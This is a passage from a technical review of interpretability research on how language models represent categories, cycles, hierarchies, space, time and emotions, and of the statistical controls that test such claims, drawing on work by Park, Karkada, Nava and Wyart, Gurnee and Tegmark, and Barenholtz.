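Kinds of animal have no cyclic order to check, so Park and colleagues derived the geometry they should have from a requirement on steering. Their theory concerns the last step of the model's computation, which gives each token y in the vocabulary a probability proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)). Here λ is the model's final activation and γ(y) is the token's unembedding vector, which is the same for every prompt. They therefore compute the vector for "bird" from the unembedding vectors of bird words, without using any prompts.

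Park and colleagues first whiten the vocabulary:

g(y) = Σ^(−1/2)·(γ(y) − μ)

Here μ is the average unembedding vector and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the vectors vary in each direction. Whitening turns the stretched cloud of vectors into a round one, with equal variance in every direction. If we also apply the inverse transpose of the whitening matrix to λ, the output probabilities stay the same, but the distances and angles between words can change a great deal.

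Now suppose that we add a vector ℓ for "animal" to the final activation. Animal words should become more likely, but "dog" should not gain on "owl", because then the vector would carry more than the concept of an animal. The log-odds of "dog" against "owl" change by

ℓ·(g(dog) − g(owl))

so this has to be zero, and every animal word must have the same dot product with ℓ. Park and colleagues prove from this that the vector for a category is perpendicular to the step from it to any of its subcategories:

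ℓ_animal · (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0

The vector for "mammal" is then the vector for "animal" plus a perpendicular vector that narrows the category. The vectors for "mammal", "bird", "fish" and "reptile" form the corners of a polytope, and the differences between them are perpendicular to the vector for "animal". In the abstract of an early version, Park and colleagues said that simple categories are simplices. In the published version, they describe categories as polytopes and derive simplices only for those whose probabilities the model can vary freely.

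To test this, they took 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. They estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words in Gemma-2B's vocabulary. The remaining words had projections onto the vector close to 1, as predicted, while random words had projections near 0. The cosine between a category's vector and the step to its subcategory was also near 0, meaning the two were nearly perpendicular, as the theory predicts. This pattern disappeared without whitening.

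Adding the vector from "plant" to "animal" would shift the output log-odds of animal words against plant words by a calculated average of 5.13, and those of reptile words against mammal words by only −0.06. But the reptile–mammal shift had a standard deviation of 1.22, enough to change the odds of a typical pair more than threefold. These effects follow directly from dot products between vocabulary vectors and are the same for every prompt, so they give no information about earlier layers.

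### Random categories and the replies

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, ran the same analysis on meaningless categories. An earlier forum post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language*, gives examples, including a category of "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". Five such categories produced the same kind of simplex and apparent orthogonality as the animals, and so did an untrained model's random unembedding vectors.

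The simplices are unsurprising because three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and four form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane. In Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions, any set of up to 2,049 random points will form a simplex. Two random directions in this space are also nearly perpendicular, since the cosine between them averages 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.02. Whitening brings real word vectors closer to perpendicular by shrinking the directions in which they vary most.

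The orthogonality between a category and its refinement can also follow from the way the categories are built. Take 100 words whose vectors are perpendicular to one another and have squared length s. Call all 100 the parent category, and any 30 of them the child. If p is the average of the parent's vectors and c the average of the child's, then

p·p = s/100 and c·p = s/100, so p·(c − p) = 0

The step from parent to child is exactly perpendicular to the parent, whatever the words mean. Park and colleagues derive essentially this result in their appendix. In their example, the child is the set of words "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and the parent is the same set plus "France", "scientist" and "diamond".

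In a comment on the forum post, first author Kiho Park agreed that the original experiments had too few baselines and pointed to a new version with several. He also disputed the post's claim that the vectors for sadness and joy wrongly came out perpendicular when they should be opposites. The plot had not used a vector for joy, and when Park estimated one, its cosine with the sadness vector was 0.22, which is still closer to perpendicular than to opposite. According to the post's author, Park's team also argued that the two vectors need not be opposed, since some contexts make both words more likely.

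One of the new baselines replaced each category's parent with a random category. The cosine moved far from 0, which Park and colleagues took as evidence that high dimensions alone don't explain the result. But unrelated categories in a high-dimensional space should give a strongly negative cosine, because if two vectors u and v are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between u − v and v is −0.71. This baseline is therefore a poor test of whether high dimensions explain the result. It does show that a child's vector has a component in common with its parent's, but this also happens when the two share words.

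The better control, which breaks the overlap between the word lists, does show a difference from chance. It uses a separate 70% sample of words for each category, so a child category's words are no longer all included in its parent's sample. The cosine stayed close to zero with the real word vectors but moved to around −0.2 with shuffled ones. Mammal words share a component, so any large sample of them gives roughly the same average, whereas the average of random words depends on which ones are in the sample because they have little in common.

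Some of the orthogonality is automatic even then. With plain averages, the vector for "animal" (p) is the average of the vectors for its kinds (c), weighted by size, so the values of p·(c − p), weighted the same way, must add up to zero. But each kind's value is also near zero, which the averaging does not guarantee. Fish, birds and mammals therefore have about the same amount of the animal component.

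The size of a simplex is more informative than its existence. A commenter on the forum post found simplices among random tokens from Gemma's vocabulary too, but their corners were closer to the centre than those of the animals. Averaging 100 perpendicular vectors leaves a vector only a tenth as long as each of them, whereas a component that all the words share keeps its full length. The distances between corners also help, because unrelated categories of similar size should all be about equally far apart. In Gemma-2B, sibling categories such as mammals and birds had similar vectors, and this similarity vanished when Park and colleagues shuffled the words. *When Language Representations Interact* also reports that distances between languages reflect how similar they are.

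The objection is therefore right about the simplices and weakens the evidence from orthogonality, but it doesn't explain why held-out words project correctly or why related categories have similar vectors.

### Whether whitening finds the right geometry

Park and colleagues use whitening to estimate what they call the causal inner product, a way of measuring angles under which concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. If this is the right geometry, it should matter which directions whitening stretches and shrinks.

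Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, tested this on a different task, transferring a concept's direction from one language to another. They compared three ways of aligning the languages: a plain rotation, a rotation after real whitening, and a rotation after fake whitening. The fake whitening, called a matched-spectrum test, kept the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which set the amounts of stretching, but replaced its directions with random ones. Over 17 models and four language pairs, real whitening beat the plain rotation in 50.3% of cases, and fake whitening beat it in 51.0% (p = 0.95 for the difference).

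Each kind of whitening beat the plain rotation only about half the time, so there was hardly any benefit that the right directions could explain. This is evidence against a general advantage for the causal geometry, but it does not test the claim about categories. Testing that claim would require whitening Gemma's vocabulary with the fake matrix and checking whether parents and their refinements were still perpendicular.

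In the same work, Acharya and colleagues found that concept directions taken from activations lay mostly where the vocabulary varies little, while directions taken from pairs of unembedding vectors lay where it varies a lot. This makes it harder to extend the polytopes to inner layers. Park and colleagues say their whitening method works only for the final layer, and they leave the geometry of the inner layers as an open question.

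### Controls for a claimed shape

The basic control is to shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of layer and plane. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) did this for part of their procedure. Their paper, *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, studies how Pythia 6.9B, GPT-J 6B and Llama 3.1 8B add and multiply two-digit numbers. They looked for the shapes of 108 quantities, such as the answer's digits and the carry, at the equals sign before the answer. They kept a direction only if the centroids varied along it more than in 99% of 1,000 random relabellings. Nava and Wyart shuffled the pairing of words and vectors in their trees. They also compared whole groups of principal components, because two components with equal variance can mix freely and may look different between datasets.

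A claimed loop should also fit the data better than a smooth curve that doesn't close, to guard against mistaking the waves that PCA produces for a loop. Kumar and colleagues used a cubic curve as the baseline and accepted a circle, helix or other named shape only if the data favoured it by a factor of about 150. The cubic came first in only 13 of 1,457 cases, and a simple circle in only four. Most cases favoured a ribbon, which is a helix whose radius changes with the value, and most of the rest favoured a torus, so testing only circles against random scatter would have confirmed the wrong shape.

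Berdnikov and Liokumovich also compared possible shapes for how the models represent the sky. A flat star chart has to cut the sky along a line, so neighboring stars on either side of the cut end up far apart on the chart. The coordinate that would create this cut had no positive weight in the models' leading components, which rules out a flat chart in those components.

Another control removes the effect of the answer that the model is about to give. Near the last layer, the activation turns towards the unembedding vector of the next token. If a researcher groups activations by answer, their centroids may therefore simply copy the arrangement of the answer tokens in the vocabulary. The ring that Wurgaft and colleagues read at layer 28 of 32, grouped by the correct day, is open to this explanation. Kumar and colleagues tested for it by removing the answer token's direction u, scaled to length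 one, from each activation h:

h′ = h − (h·u)u

In a separate run, they rescaled every activation to length one, so that differences in length could not create the shape.

They then tested whether each shape came from the labelled quantity or a related one. In 23 × 17 = 391, the last digit of the answer depends only on 3 × 7 = 21, so a loop for the last digit may be part of the representation of 21. They removed the directions of related quantities and counted a shape as the quantity's own only if its advantage over the cubic curve then grew. This held for 18% of the shapes in the unaltered activations, 20% after removing the answer direction and 19% after rescaling. The rule is strict, since a shape that survives the removal with a slightly smaller advantage still fails. But most of the shapes they found can't be attributed to the labelled quantity without further evidence.

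Although those percentages were stable, the shapes that passed varied among the three versions of the activations. Kumar and colleagues had four criteria in all, including an effect on the model's output. Twenty-six combinations of model, task, layer and quantity met all four in at least one version, but only five did so in all three. A claim about an individual shape should therefore come with results for each version.

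Finally, the shape should predict members left out of the fit. Berdnikov and Liokumovich fitted their sphere to 187 objects at a time and predicted the position of the remaining one. At their best layers, the six successful models had a median error of 12° to 21°, compared with 90° for random guesses. The regression explained at most 65% to 85% of the variance in position, depending on the model. With eight components and 188 unrelated objects, it would explain about 4% of the variance in the data used for fitting and none in new objects.

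The sphere is therefore well beyond what chance would produce, but the test was fairly easy. Berdnikov and Liokumovich kept the kinds of prompt that gave better results. With more generic prompts, such as "the age of X is estimated to be", the signal almost vanished from the top eight components. When they left out a star, the rest of its constellation and its neighbours stayed in the data. Leaving out a whole region of the sky would be a harder test, because the model's arrangement of the remaining stars would have to be enough to place the missing ones.

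## How word statistics produce circles, curves and trees

PCA produces arches and waves for any sequence in which close members are more similar than distant ones. In a language model, that similarity could come directly from text, because people mention January near February more often than near August. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea into a theory that predicts the shape word vectors will form from counts of how often the words appear together.

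### From counts to vectors

Let Pᵢ be the probability of word i, and Pᵢⱼ the probability of finding words i and j close together, which here means within 16 words. If the two words had nothing to do with each other, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. The normalized co-occurrence matrix M records how far each pair departs from this:

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

An unrelated pair scores 0, and a pair that appears together twice as often as expected by chance scores 2/3. The scores stay between −2 and 2. They are close to pointwise mutual information, log(Pᵢⱼ/PᵢPⱼ), an older measure that gives 0.69 for the second pair.

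The static word embeddings of Mikolov and colleagues, known as word2vec, come from a training method that pulls together the vectors of words that appear together and pushes unrelated ones apart. Karkada and colleagues build on an earlier result that this roughly amounts to choosing vectors whose dot products match M, by minimising

Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ − Mᵢⱼ)²

over all pairs of words. An exact match is usually impossible, because each vector has far fewer entries than there are words. The best match uses the eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector is a pattern v, with one number per word, that M only rescales, so that Mv = λv. The factor λ is its eigenvalue, and M is a weighted sum of these patterns:

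M = λ₁v₁v₁ᵀ + λ₂v₂v₂ᵀ + …

Keeping the d terms with the largest positive eigenvalues gives the smallest error, so the vector for word i is

wᵢ = (√λ₁·v₁(i), √λ₂·v₂(i), …, √λ_d·v_d(i))

If the vectors have enough dimensions to reproduce M, the dot products between the month vectors are the months' block of M. After that block is centred, its eigenvectors are the months' principal components.

### Why distance produces waves

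Now suppose that co-occurrence depends only on the distance between two members, so that January and February score the same as June and July. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry. Write C(a) for the score of two members a steps apart, and take a cyclic family with n members. We can test whether the wave cos(2πkj/n), which completes k cycles over the family, is an eigenvector. Multiplying it by M gives, at member i,

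Σₐ C(a)·cos(2πk(i + a)/n) = [Σₐ C(a)·cos(2πka/n)] · cos(2πki/n)

The sine terms cancel because C is the same in both directions. This leaves the original wave times a constant, so the wave is an eigenvector and the bracket is its eigenvalue. The matching sine wave has the same eigenvalue. For k = 1, these two waves trace a circle.

The four compass points, in the order north, east, south, west, make an example small enough to work through by hand. In this example, each word scores 1 with itself, 0.5 with each neighbour and 0.2 with its opposite.

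| Pattern (north, east, south, west) | Eigenvalue | Eigenvalue if opposites score 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 2.2 | 2.6 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 0.4 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 0.4 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 1 − 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.2 | 0.6 |

Centring removes the first pattern, which is the same for all four words. The two patterns with eigenvalue 0.8 place the words at the corners of a square, with north at (0.63, 0), east at (0, 0.63), south at (−0.63, 0) and west at (0, −0.63). The last pattern raises north and south by 0.22 and lowers east and west by the same amount, bending the square into a saddle. The months form a similar saddle, which would explain why the loops Modell and colleagues plotted in three dimensions were bent.

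The last column raises the score for opposites to 0.6, as if people often wrote "north and south" and "east and west". The leading component after centring is now (1, −1, 1, −1), which groups north with south and east with west. The square is still there in the second and third components, but a plot of the first two would not show it. The scores still depend only on distance, so translation symmetry still determines which patterns are possible, but the way C varies with distance determines which of them comes first. With four members, the alternating pattern comes first whenever opposites score higher than neighbours.

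Karkada and colleagues found that the scores for months and years fall off roughly exponentially with distance, as exp(−distance/σ). A wave with frequency k then has variance proportional to 1/(1 + σ²k²), so the slowest waves have the most variance. For an open sequence such as the years, the slowest waves form the familiar arch and the faster ones add ripples to it.

These waves also make the year easy to decode, because a linear probe can combine them into a straight line, as a Fourier series does. Karkada and colleagues prove that the probe's squared error falls at least as fast as 1/r when it uses r components. For positions on a map, the bound is 1/√r. Probes can thus recover dates and places from word counts alone, so static embeddings are a natural baseline for probes of larger models.

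### How well the theory fits

Karkada and colleagues took their counts from 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 25,000. The scores between months followed the exponential curve except on the diagonal, where each word is paired with itself. This misfit matters little, because changing every diagonal entry by the same amount shifts all the eigenvalues equally and doesn't change their order.

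*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) measured the fit in a smaller Wikipedia sample of 17 million words. The average score for each interval explained 87% of the variance in the scores for individual pairs of months. Over the first four components, the predicted and actual vectors for a month had an average cosine of 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the labels were shuffled. But both groups calculated their embeddings directly from M instead of training a network. Their results show that the text is nearly symmetrical, and the circle follows algebraically from that symmetry.

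Gemma 2 2B, a language model trained to predict tokens, is a more independent test. Its representations of the months form a circle, and those of years form a rippled curve. The leading components for the US states vary slowly across the map, as in the theory. The comparison is visual. Karkada and colleagues also left out the first component for the states because it separated one-token names from two-token names.

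Several departures from the predicted shapes have recognisable causes. The curve of years for Wikipedia has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has many articles about them. "May" lies off the circle of months in static embeddings because it is also a verb. In Gemma 2 2B, it stays off the circle in every layer when the prompt is only that word, but moves towards its proper place when the prompt begins "The month of the year is". The theory covers only static embeddings, so it does not explain this correction.

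### Deleting the links between months

The circle of months can largely survive when the scores between months are deleted, so it does not come only from people writing about neighbouring months together. Karkada and colleagues set all 144 entries between months in the matrix to 0, the score for unrelated words, and recalculated the embeddings. They describe this as removing all sentences that contain two months, but they edited only the matrix and did not retrain a language model. With vectors of 1,000 entries, the months other than May still formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products came close to the deleted scores.

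The explanation is that many other words are seasonal too. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Suppose that each word i has a favourite time of year tᵢ and that its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = Pᵢ·(1 + g(t − tᵢ))

where g is highest at 0 and falls off on either side. If two words are independent once we know the time of year, averaging over the year gives

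Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ·(1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ))

where K depends only on how far apart the two favourite times are. The time of year is a latent variable, meaning that it affects the counts without appearing in them, and it produces translation symmetry by itself. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow with the number of seasonal words, whereas the edit changes only 144 entries. An embedding with 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words cannot store every entry separately, so it keeps the patterns that many words share. "December" and "January" end up close together because both appear near "ski".

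Karkada and colleagues checked this by building embeddings from only the months and a few helper words, with the entries between months still at 0. Ten seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words "one" to "seventeen" were not.

The circle therefore doesn't depend on people listing the months in order. It still comes entirely from word statistics, but those statistics follow the real seasons, so explaining the circle by the text is compatible with explaining it by the structure of the year.

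### Chords and the night sky

Storan and colleagues extended the theory from distances along a line or circle to any symmetry group, a set of transformations that leave the co-occurrence scores unchanged. In 371 Bach chorales, the scores between the 24 major and minor chords barely change under transposition and inversion. In their leading plane, the chord vectors form the circle of fifths, where neighbours are a fifth apart rather than a semitone. Here too, the scores determine which of the possible circles comes first. The same circle appeared in ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences.

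For objects on a sphere, the waves are spherical harmonics. The three slowest are the coordinates x, y and z, so plotting them together reproduces the sphere, and the faster ones oscillate across its surface. Storan and colleagues found this sequence in the night-sky activations that Berdnikov and Liokumovich had released. In Mistral Large 2, components 1 to 4 mostly hold the coordinates and components 5 to 8 the next set of harmonics. Five of the seven models show the same order.

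The evidence that the sphere comes from text is weaker. Storan and colleagues tested 24 astronomy books and kept the four in which co-occurrence was significantly related to position in the sky. Vectors from those four books matched the true positions with an average cosine of 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled objects and 0.92 in the language model. Choosing the books this way favours the result, though only about one of the 24 should pass by luck. In the 17 million words of Wikipedia, co-occurrence was unrelated to sky position. Storan and colleagues estimate that 32 to 64 times as much text like the star guides would produce a sphere as clear as the model's. It seems plausible that a large model's training data contains that much.

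### How a hierarchy splits

Nava and Wyart start from the same matrix M but measure distance as the number of steps through WordNet's tree. They assume the average score is positive and falls with distance. In their Wikipedia-style embeddings, the fitted curve falls by about 70% with each step, although individual pairs scatter widely around it.

Their example has "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, "flower" and "tree" under "plant", and "bird" and "fish" under "animal". To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that a word scores 1 with itself and that the score halves with each step through the hierarchy. The pattern with 1 at "bird", −1 at "fish" and 0 elsewhere is then an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.75. Multiplying the matrix of scores by this pattern gives 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 at "bird" and −0.75 at "fish". It gives 0 at every other word, because each is equally far from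 "bird" and "fish". The contrast between "flower" and "tree" has the same eigenvalue.

Now give 1 to the three plant words and −1 to the three animal words. At "plant" the result is

(1 + 0.5 + 0.5) − (0.25 + 0.125 + 0.125) = 1.5

and the other five words also give 1.5 or −1.5. At "organism" everything cancels. The split between plants and animals therefore has twice the variance of the split between birds and fish, because all the words within a branch reinforce one another. The coarse-to-fine order that Nava and Wyart proved comes from this reinforcement.

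They tested the prediction on 15-word trees drawn from WordNet, with up to 5,000 trees for each starting concept. They excluded ambiguous words and words missing from Gemma's vocabulary. In both word2vec-style embeddings and the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B, the leading components matched the theory better than they did with shuffled labels. Within a language model, the theory is most likely to work for unembedding vectors, because each token has a fixed one, as in a static embedding.

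Nava and Wyart repeated Park and colleagues' test for near-perpendicular refinements on artificial vectors generated from the same fitted curve alone, and the cosines again came out near 0. Near-perpendicular refinements are therefore not evidence that a model has developed a special mechanism for hierarchy.

### When the structure forms during training

Static embeddings learn from pairs of words, but a language model predicts the next token from a long context that it may see only once, so it is unclear how the model learns that two contexts are similar. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis studied this with toy languages in *Structure Before Collapse* (2026). One language had 800 inputs, each combining a unique identifier with a colour and a shape, such as "dark red" and "small circle". The correct output for each input was one of eight unrelated labels, such as RED_CIRCLE.

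The labels did not indicate that a red circle resembles a red square, but after 30 passes through the data, inputs that shared a colour or shape had similar vectors. Similarity in the inputs can therefore produce structure without shared next words. After 10,000 passes, the largest network had moved towards an arrangement in which all labels were equally far apart. This shift came from thousands of passes over a tiny dataset, so it gives little reason to expect the same in a large language model.

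Word statistics seem to describe real models best near the start of training. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) replaced the attention pattern in each part of three Pythia models with its average over a corpus. Early in training, the replacement left the models' loss on real text unchanged. It began to affect the loss around the time the models learned to copy patterns from earlier in the prompt. In fully trained models, Adler and colleagues could use average attention to predict how a token's average vector changes from layer to layer. Co-occurrence counts predicted these changes less accurately, so they leave out some of what the layers do to the geometry.

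Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, come closer to dating the process. They followed 12 properties, including part of speech and type of named entity, through 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. At each checkpoint they trained a probe and measured how strongly the training loss was pushing on the directions it used. For the seven properties that come in classes, this pressure mostly peaked between steps 64 and 1,000, out of 143,000. The first clear peak in pressure came before decodability rose fastest for 11 of the 12 properties in the smaller model and nine in the larger one. When the pressure is instead dated by the step at which half of its total had accumulated, only four properties in each model show that order.

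Wang and colleagues' dates apply to individual properties, because a probe can learn to separate nouns from verbs however the classes are arranged. They did not examine circles, curves or trees. Dating the weekday ring would require extracting the centroids of the seven days at every checkpoint and finding when they first fall into order.

### Compression, correlation and a second way to make a circle

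Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) show in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that overlap between concept vectors can help a network when the concepts tend to occur together, whereas the usual account of superposition treats overlap as interference that a network has to keep small. They trained a small network to compress and then reconstruct a list of which of 10,000 words appear in a passage. Words such as "December" and "Christmas" got overlapping vectors, so the presence of one helped to reconstruct the other. With 1,000 dimensions, the months formed a circle.

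The circle depended on how much the network had to compress its input. As Prieto and colleagues added dimensions, the months became perpendicular and the circle disappeared, but the Roman numerals stayed in order. In an artificial dataset of 12 features with cyclic correlations, the network arranged the features in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions, put pairs of features in opposite directions with six to ten, and gave each feature its own direction with 12. The same correlations can therefore produce different shapes. This network only had to reproduce its input, and with enough dimensions it could do so without using the correlations, whereas word2vec has to match them.

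Prieto and colleagues also produced shapes from data without any correlations. They trained a network to predict the direction from one US city to another, and no pair of cities appeared more than once. The network learned a map, because subtracting coordinates is an easy way to solve the task. When they kept only the directions in the network's representations that held the coordinates, accuracy fell from 98% to 93%. When they removed those directions and kept the rest, it fell to 22%. Networks trained on clock-like arithmetic similarly form circles because circles make that task easy to solve.

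A circle of months in a language model could therefore come from the statistics of text, from a need to calculate with months, or from both. A match with the co-occurrence counts supports the first origin but doesn't exclude the second. The circle's origin also doesn't show whether or how the model uses it. A word2vec embedding contains the circle but has no later layers that could use it, while a language model might learn the circle from text and then use it. The months in Llama 3.1 8B form a circle at the input, but according to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), the model finds the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers and converting 14 to February.

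## Whether a readable map shows knowledge of the world

Word counts alone can arrange the months in a circle, so finding that circle in a language model doesn't show that the model has learned anything beyond those counts. The third premise, that the arrangement reflects knowledge of the domain, needs stronger evidence. The best-known evidence comes from *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), in which Gurnee and Tegmark recovered a map of the world from Llama-2's activations.

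### The map in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark collected names with a known position in space or time. These included 39,585 places around the world, among them cities, lakes and buildings, and 37,539 historical figures with their years of death. They ran each name through the model, recorded the activation at its last token, and trained a linear probe to predict the coordinates or the date. They scored the probes on names left out of the training, using

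R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is the true value, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0.

| What the linear probe predicts | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places worldwide | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Coordinates of places in the United States | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Coordinates of places in New York City | 0.22 | 0.36 |
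| Year of death of historical figures | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Release date of songs, films and books, 1950–2020 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Date of New York Times headlines, 2010–2020 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

Probe accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones, and using a prompt that asked for the location made almost no difference.

Gurnee and Tegmark also saw how such a result could mislead. Suppose that the model has no map, only a separate direction u for each country, and that the activation for a place contains the direction for its country. If these directions are perpendicular and have length one, a probe can use the weights

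w = L₁u₁ + L₂u₂ + L₃u₃ + …

where L is each country's average latitude. The probe then gives every place in France the latitude of France. Plotted, its predictions look like a rough map, but the geometry comes entirely from the latitudes that the researchers supplied.

Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out of the probes' training data. For each place, they measured the error as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Random guessing gives an error of 0.5. In Llama-2-70B, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the place's country was left out. The probes put missing countries in roughly the right direction but not in the right position. The error hardly changed for missing centuries, but it rose from 0.26 to 0.43, close to chance, for missing boroughs of New York. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence for real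 spatial features, since the model might have labels for regions that cross national borders. They concluded that the models have "basic ingredients of a world model" and conjectured that a fuller causal model builds on them.

### The same probes on static word embeddings

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis for world places and historical figures using static word embeddings instead of the activations. He kept the same names, training and test split, and type of probe. He represented each name by the average of its word vectors, so "Caspian Sea" is the midpoint between the vectors for "Caspian" and "sea".

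GloVe, word2vec and fastText embeddings gave R² values of 0.50, 0.56 and 0.59 for places and 0.50, 0.42 and 0.57 for year of death. Llama-2 is clearly better, but much of the apparent map can be recovered without processing any context.

The probe can build this map from many weak cues. In GloVe, the names of eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", those of western places to "ucla" and "purdue", and those of southern places to "mozambican" and "dengue". A name's closeness to some of these words correlates with the place's latitude or longitude at up to 0.45.

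Static embeddings are useful as a control because they fail some tests. In *Beyond Decodability* (2026), they predicted a word's position in its sentence with an R² of only 0.01. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) used a simpler control, based on word frequencies in the text. Probes on activations beat this control in most layers of three of the five models.

Averaging Llama's input vectors over all the tokens of a name gave an R² of 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, about the same as static embeddings. Combining the tokens in a name therefore doesn't fully explain Llama's advantage. The remaining accuracy comes from the layers, so Barenholtz examined what they add.

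### The right country and the order within it

He compared the probes with a predictor that always outputs the average coordinates of a place's true country. It reached an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, so nearly all the variation in the dataset lies between countries. To measure order within countries, he subtracted each country's average from both the predictions and the true values, then correlated what was left. A predictor that uses only the country gets a correlation of 0 on this test. Llama-2-7B scored 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, and GloVe about 0.05 for both. For historical figures, no representation had a correlation above 0.12 within centuries.

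Barenholtz concludes that Llama's advantage is mostly in choosing the right country or century. Richer word associations should improve that choice, because places in one country share a language, a currency and institutions. But a map should also order the places within each country.

The argument is weaker for time than for space. Dates spread evenly over a century have a variance of 100²/12, or about 830, while the variance of all the death years is roughly 200,000, so more than 99% of the variation lies between centuries, whatever the model has learned. Placing people in the right century, out of 29, is also much of what one would expect a timeline to do.

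For places, the low correlations partly reflect how the probe was trained. Only about 4% of the variance lies within countries, so a probe that minimises total error gains little by fitting it. Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that a linear map could predict from the country, then trained a new probe on the remainder. Its within-country correlations were 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, up from 0.35 and 0.23. When he also removed what static embeddings could predict, the correlations were still 0.46 and 0.39. Llama-2 therefore encodes more local order than the first probe found, and much of that order cannot be recovered linearly from GloVe.

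The results for the United States dataset support the same conclusion, because the country can't help distinguish places there, yet the probes still reached 0.80 to 0.86. But the state would help, and many of the functions that Modell recovered from these places picked out single states. Barenholtz didn't run static embeddings on the American places, the headlines or the works released since 1950. Those datasets would test fine-grained order better than ones that span the whole world or 28 centuries.

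Models' answers show a similar loss of detail. In *GPSBench* (2026), models that were given coordinates named the right country in 59% to 97% of cases but the exact city in only 1% to 23%.

### Leaving out a continent

Barenholtz also left out each of five continents in turn. Every representation then did worse than guessing the average position of the missing places. Llama-2-7B had an R² of −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. Its median error in longitude was 152 degrees when the Americas were left out. For periods of history that were left out, Llama-2 had an R² of 0.19 and Pythia-2.8B, an older open model, had 0.11, while all the static vectors scored below zero.

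This failure rules out a map on which latitude and longitude are straight directions that work everywhere, but it is weaker evidence against a curved map. If the activations encode longitude through waves that run round the globe, as the theory of word statistics predicts, a weighted sum that fits Europe and Asia can give almost any value in America. Longitude also jumps from 180° east to 180° west in the Pacific, although the places on either side are neighbours. An informal post, *There is a globe in your LLM*, avoids the jump by training probes on Llama 2 to predict three-dimensional coordinates on a globe. A fairer test would train probes to predict these coordinates on some continents and test them on the others.

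### Static vectors for the right entity

Averaged word vectors can't distinguish London in England from London in Ontario. Barenholtz therefore tried Wikipedia2Vec, which has one static vector for each Wikipedia article. Each vector is trained on the words around links to the article and on the articles it is linked with. The table compares the names that have such a vector.

| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, death |
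|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The article vectors match Pythia's R² on places and come very close to Llama-2's on year of death. But Pythia's median error on places is half that of the article vectors. R² depends on squared errors, so a few names placed on the wrong continent lower it a lot. Pythia seems to place most names more precisely but to make more very large errors, perhaps because it sometimes represents the wrong place.

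The article vectors also have two advantages. They start from the correct entity, which a language model has to identify from the name, and they are trained on Wikipedia, the source of the datasets. An article about a town usually links to its region and its neighbours, so its links contain a lot of geographic information. Barenholtz presents the result as an existence proof. It shows that fixed associations can support most of the accuracy once the entity is known, but not that Llama-2 works this way.

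### Emotion and pain

The same control applies to claims about emotions. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who feel one of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. To get the vector for each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories, subtracted the average over the other emotions, and removed the main directions of variation in neutral text.

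Those stories are not public, so Barenholtz used 709 stories about 12 emotions from an independent replication. Averaged word vectors identified the right emotion in 41% to 51% of stories on new topics, compared with 8% for random guessing. The static vectors for the emotion words alone, without any stories to learn from, identified it in 28% to 33%. A story about a man who has lost his job and faces arrest still contains the vocabulary of desperation when the word "desperate" is banned.

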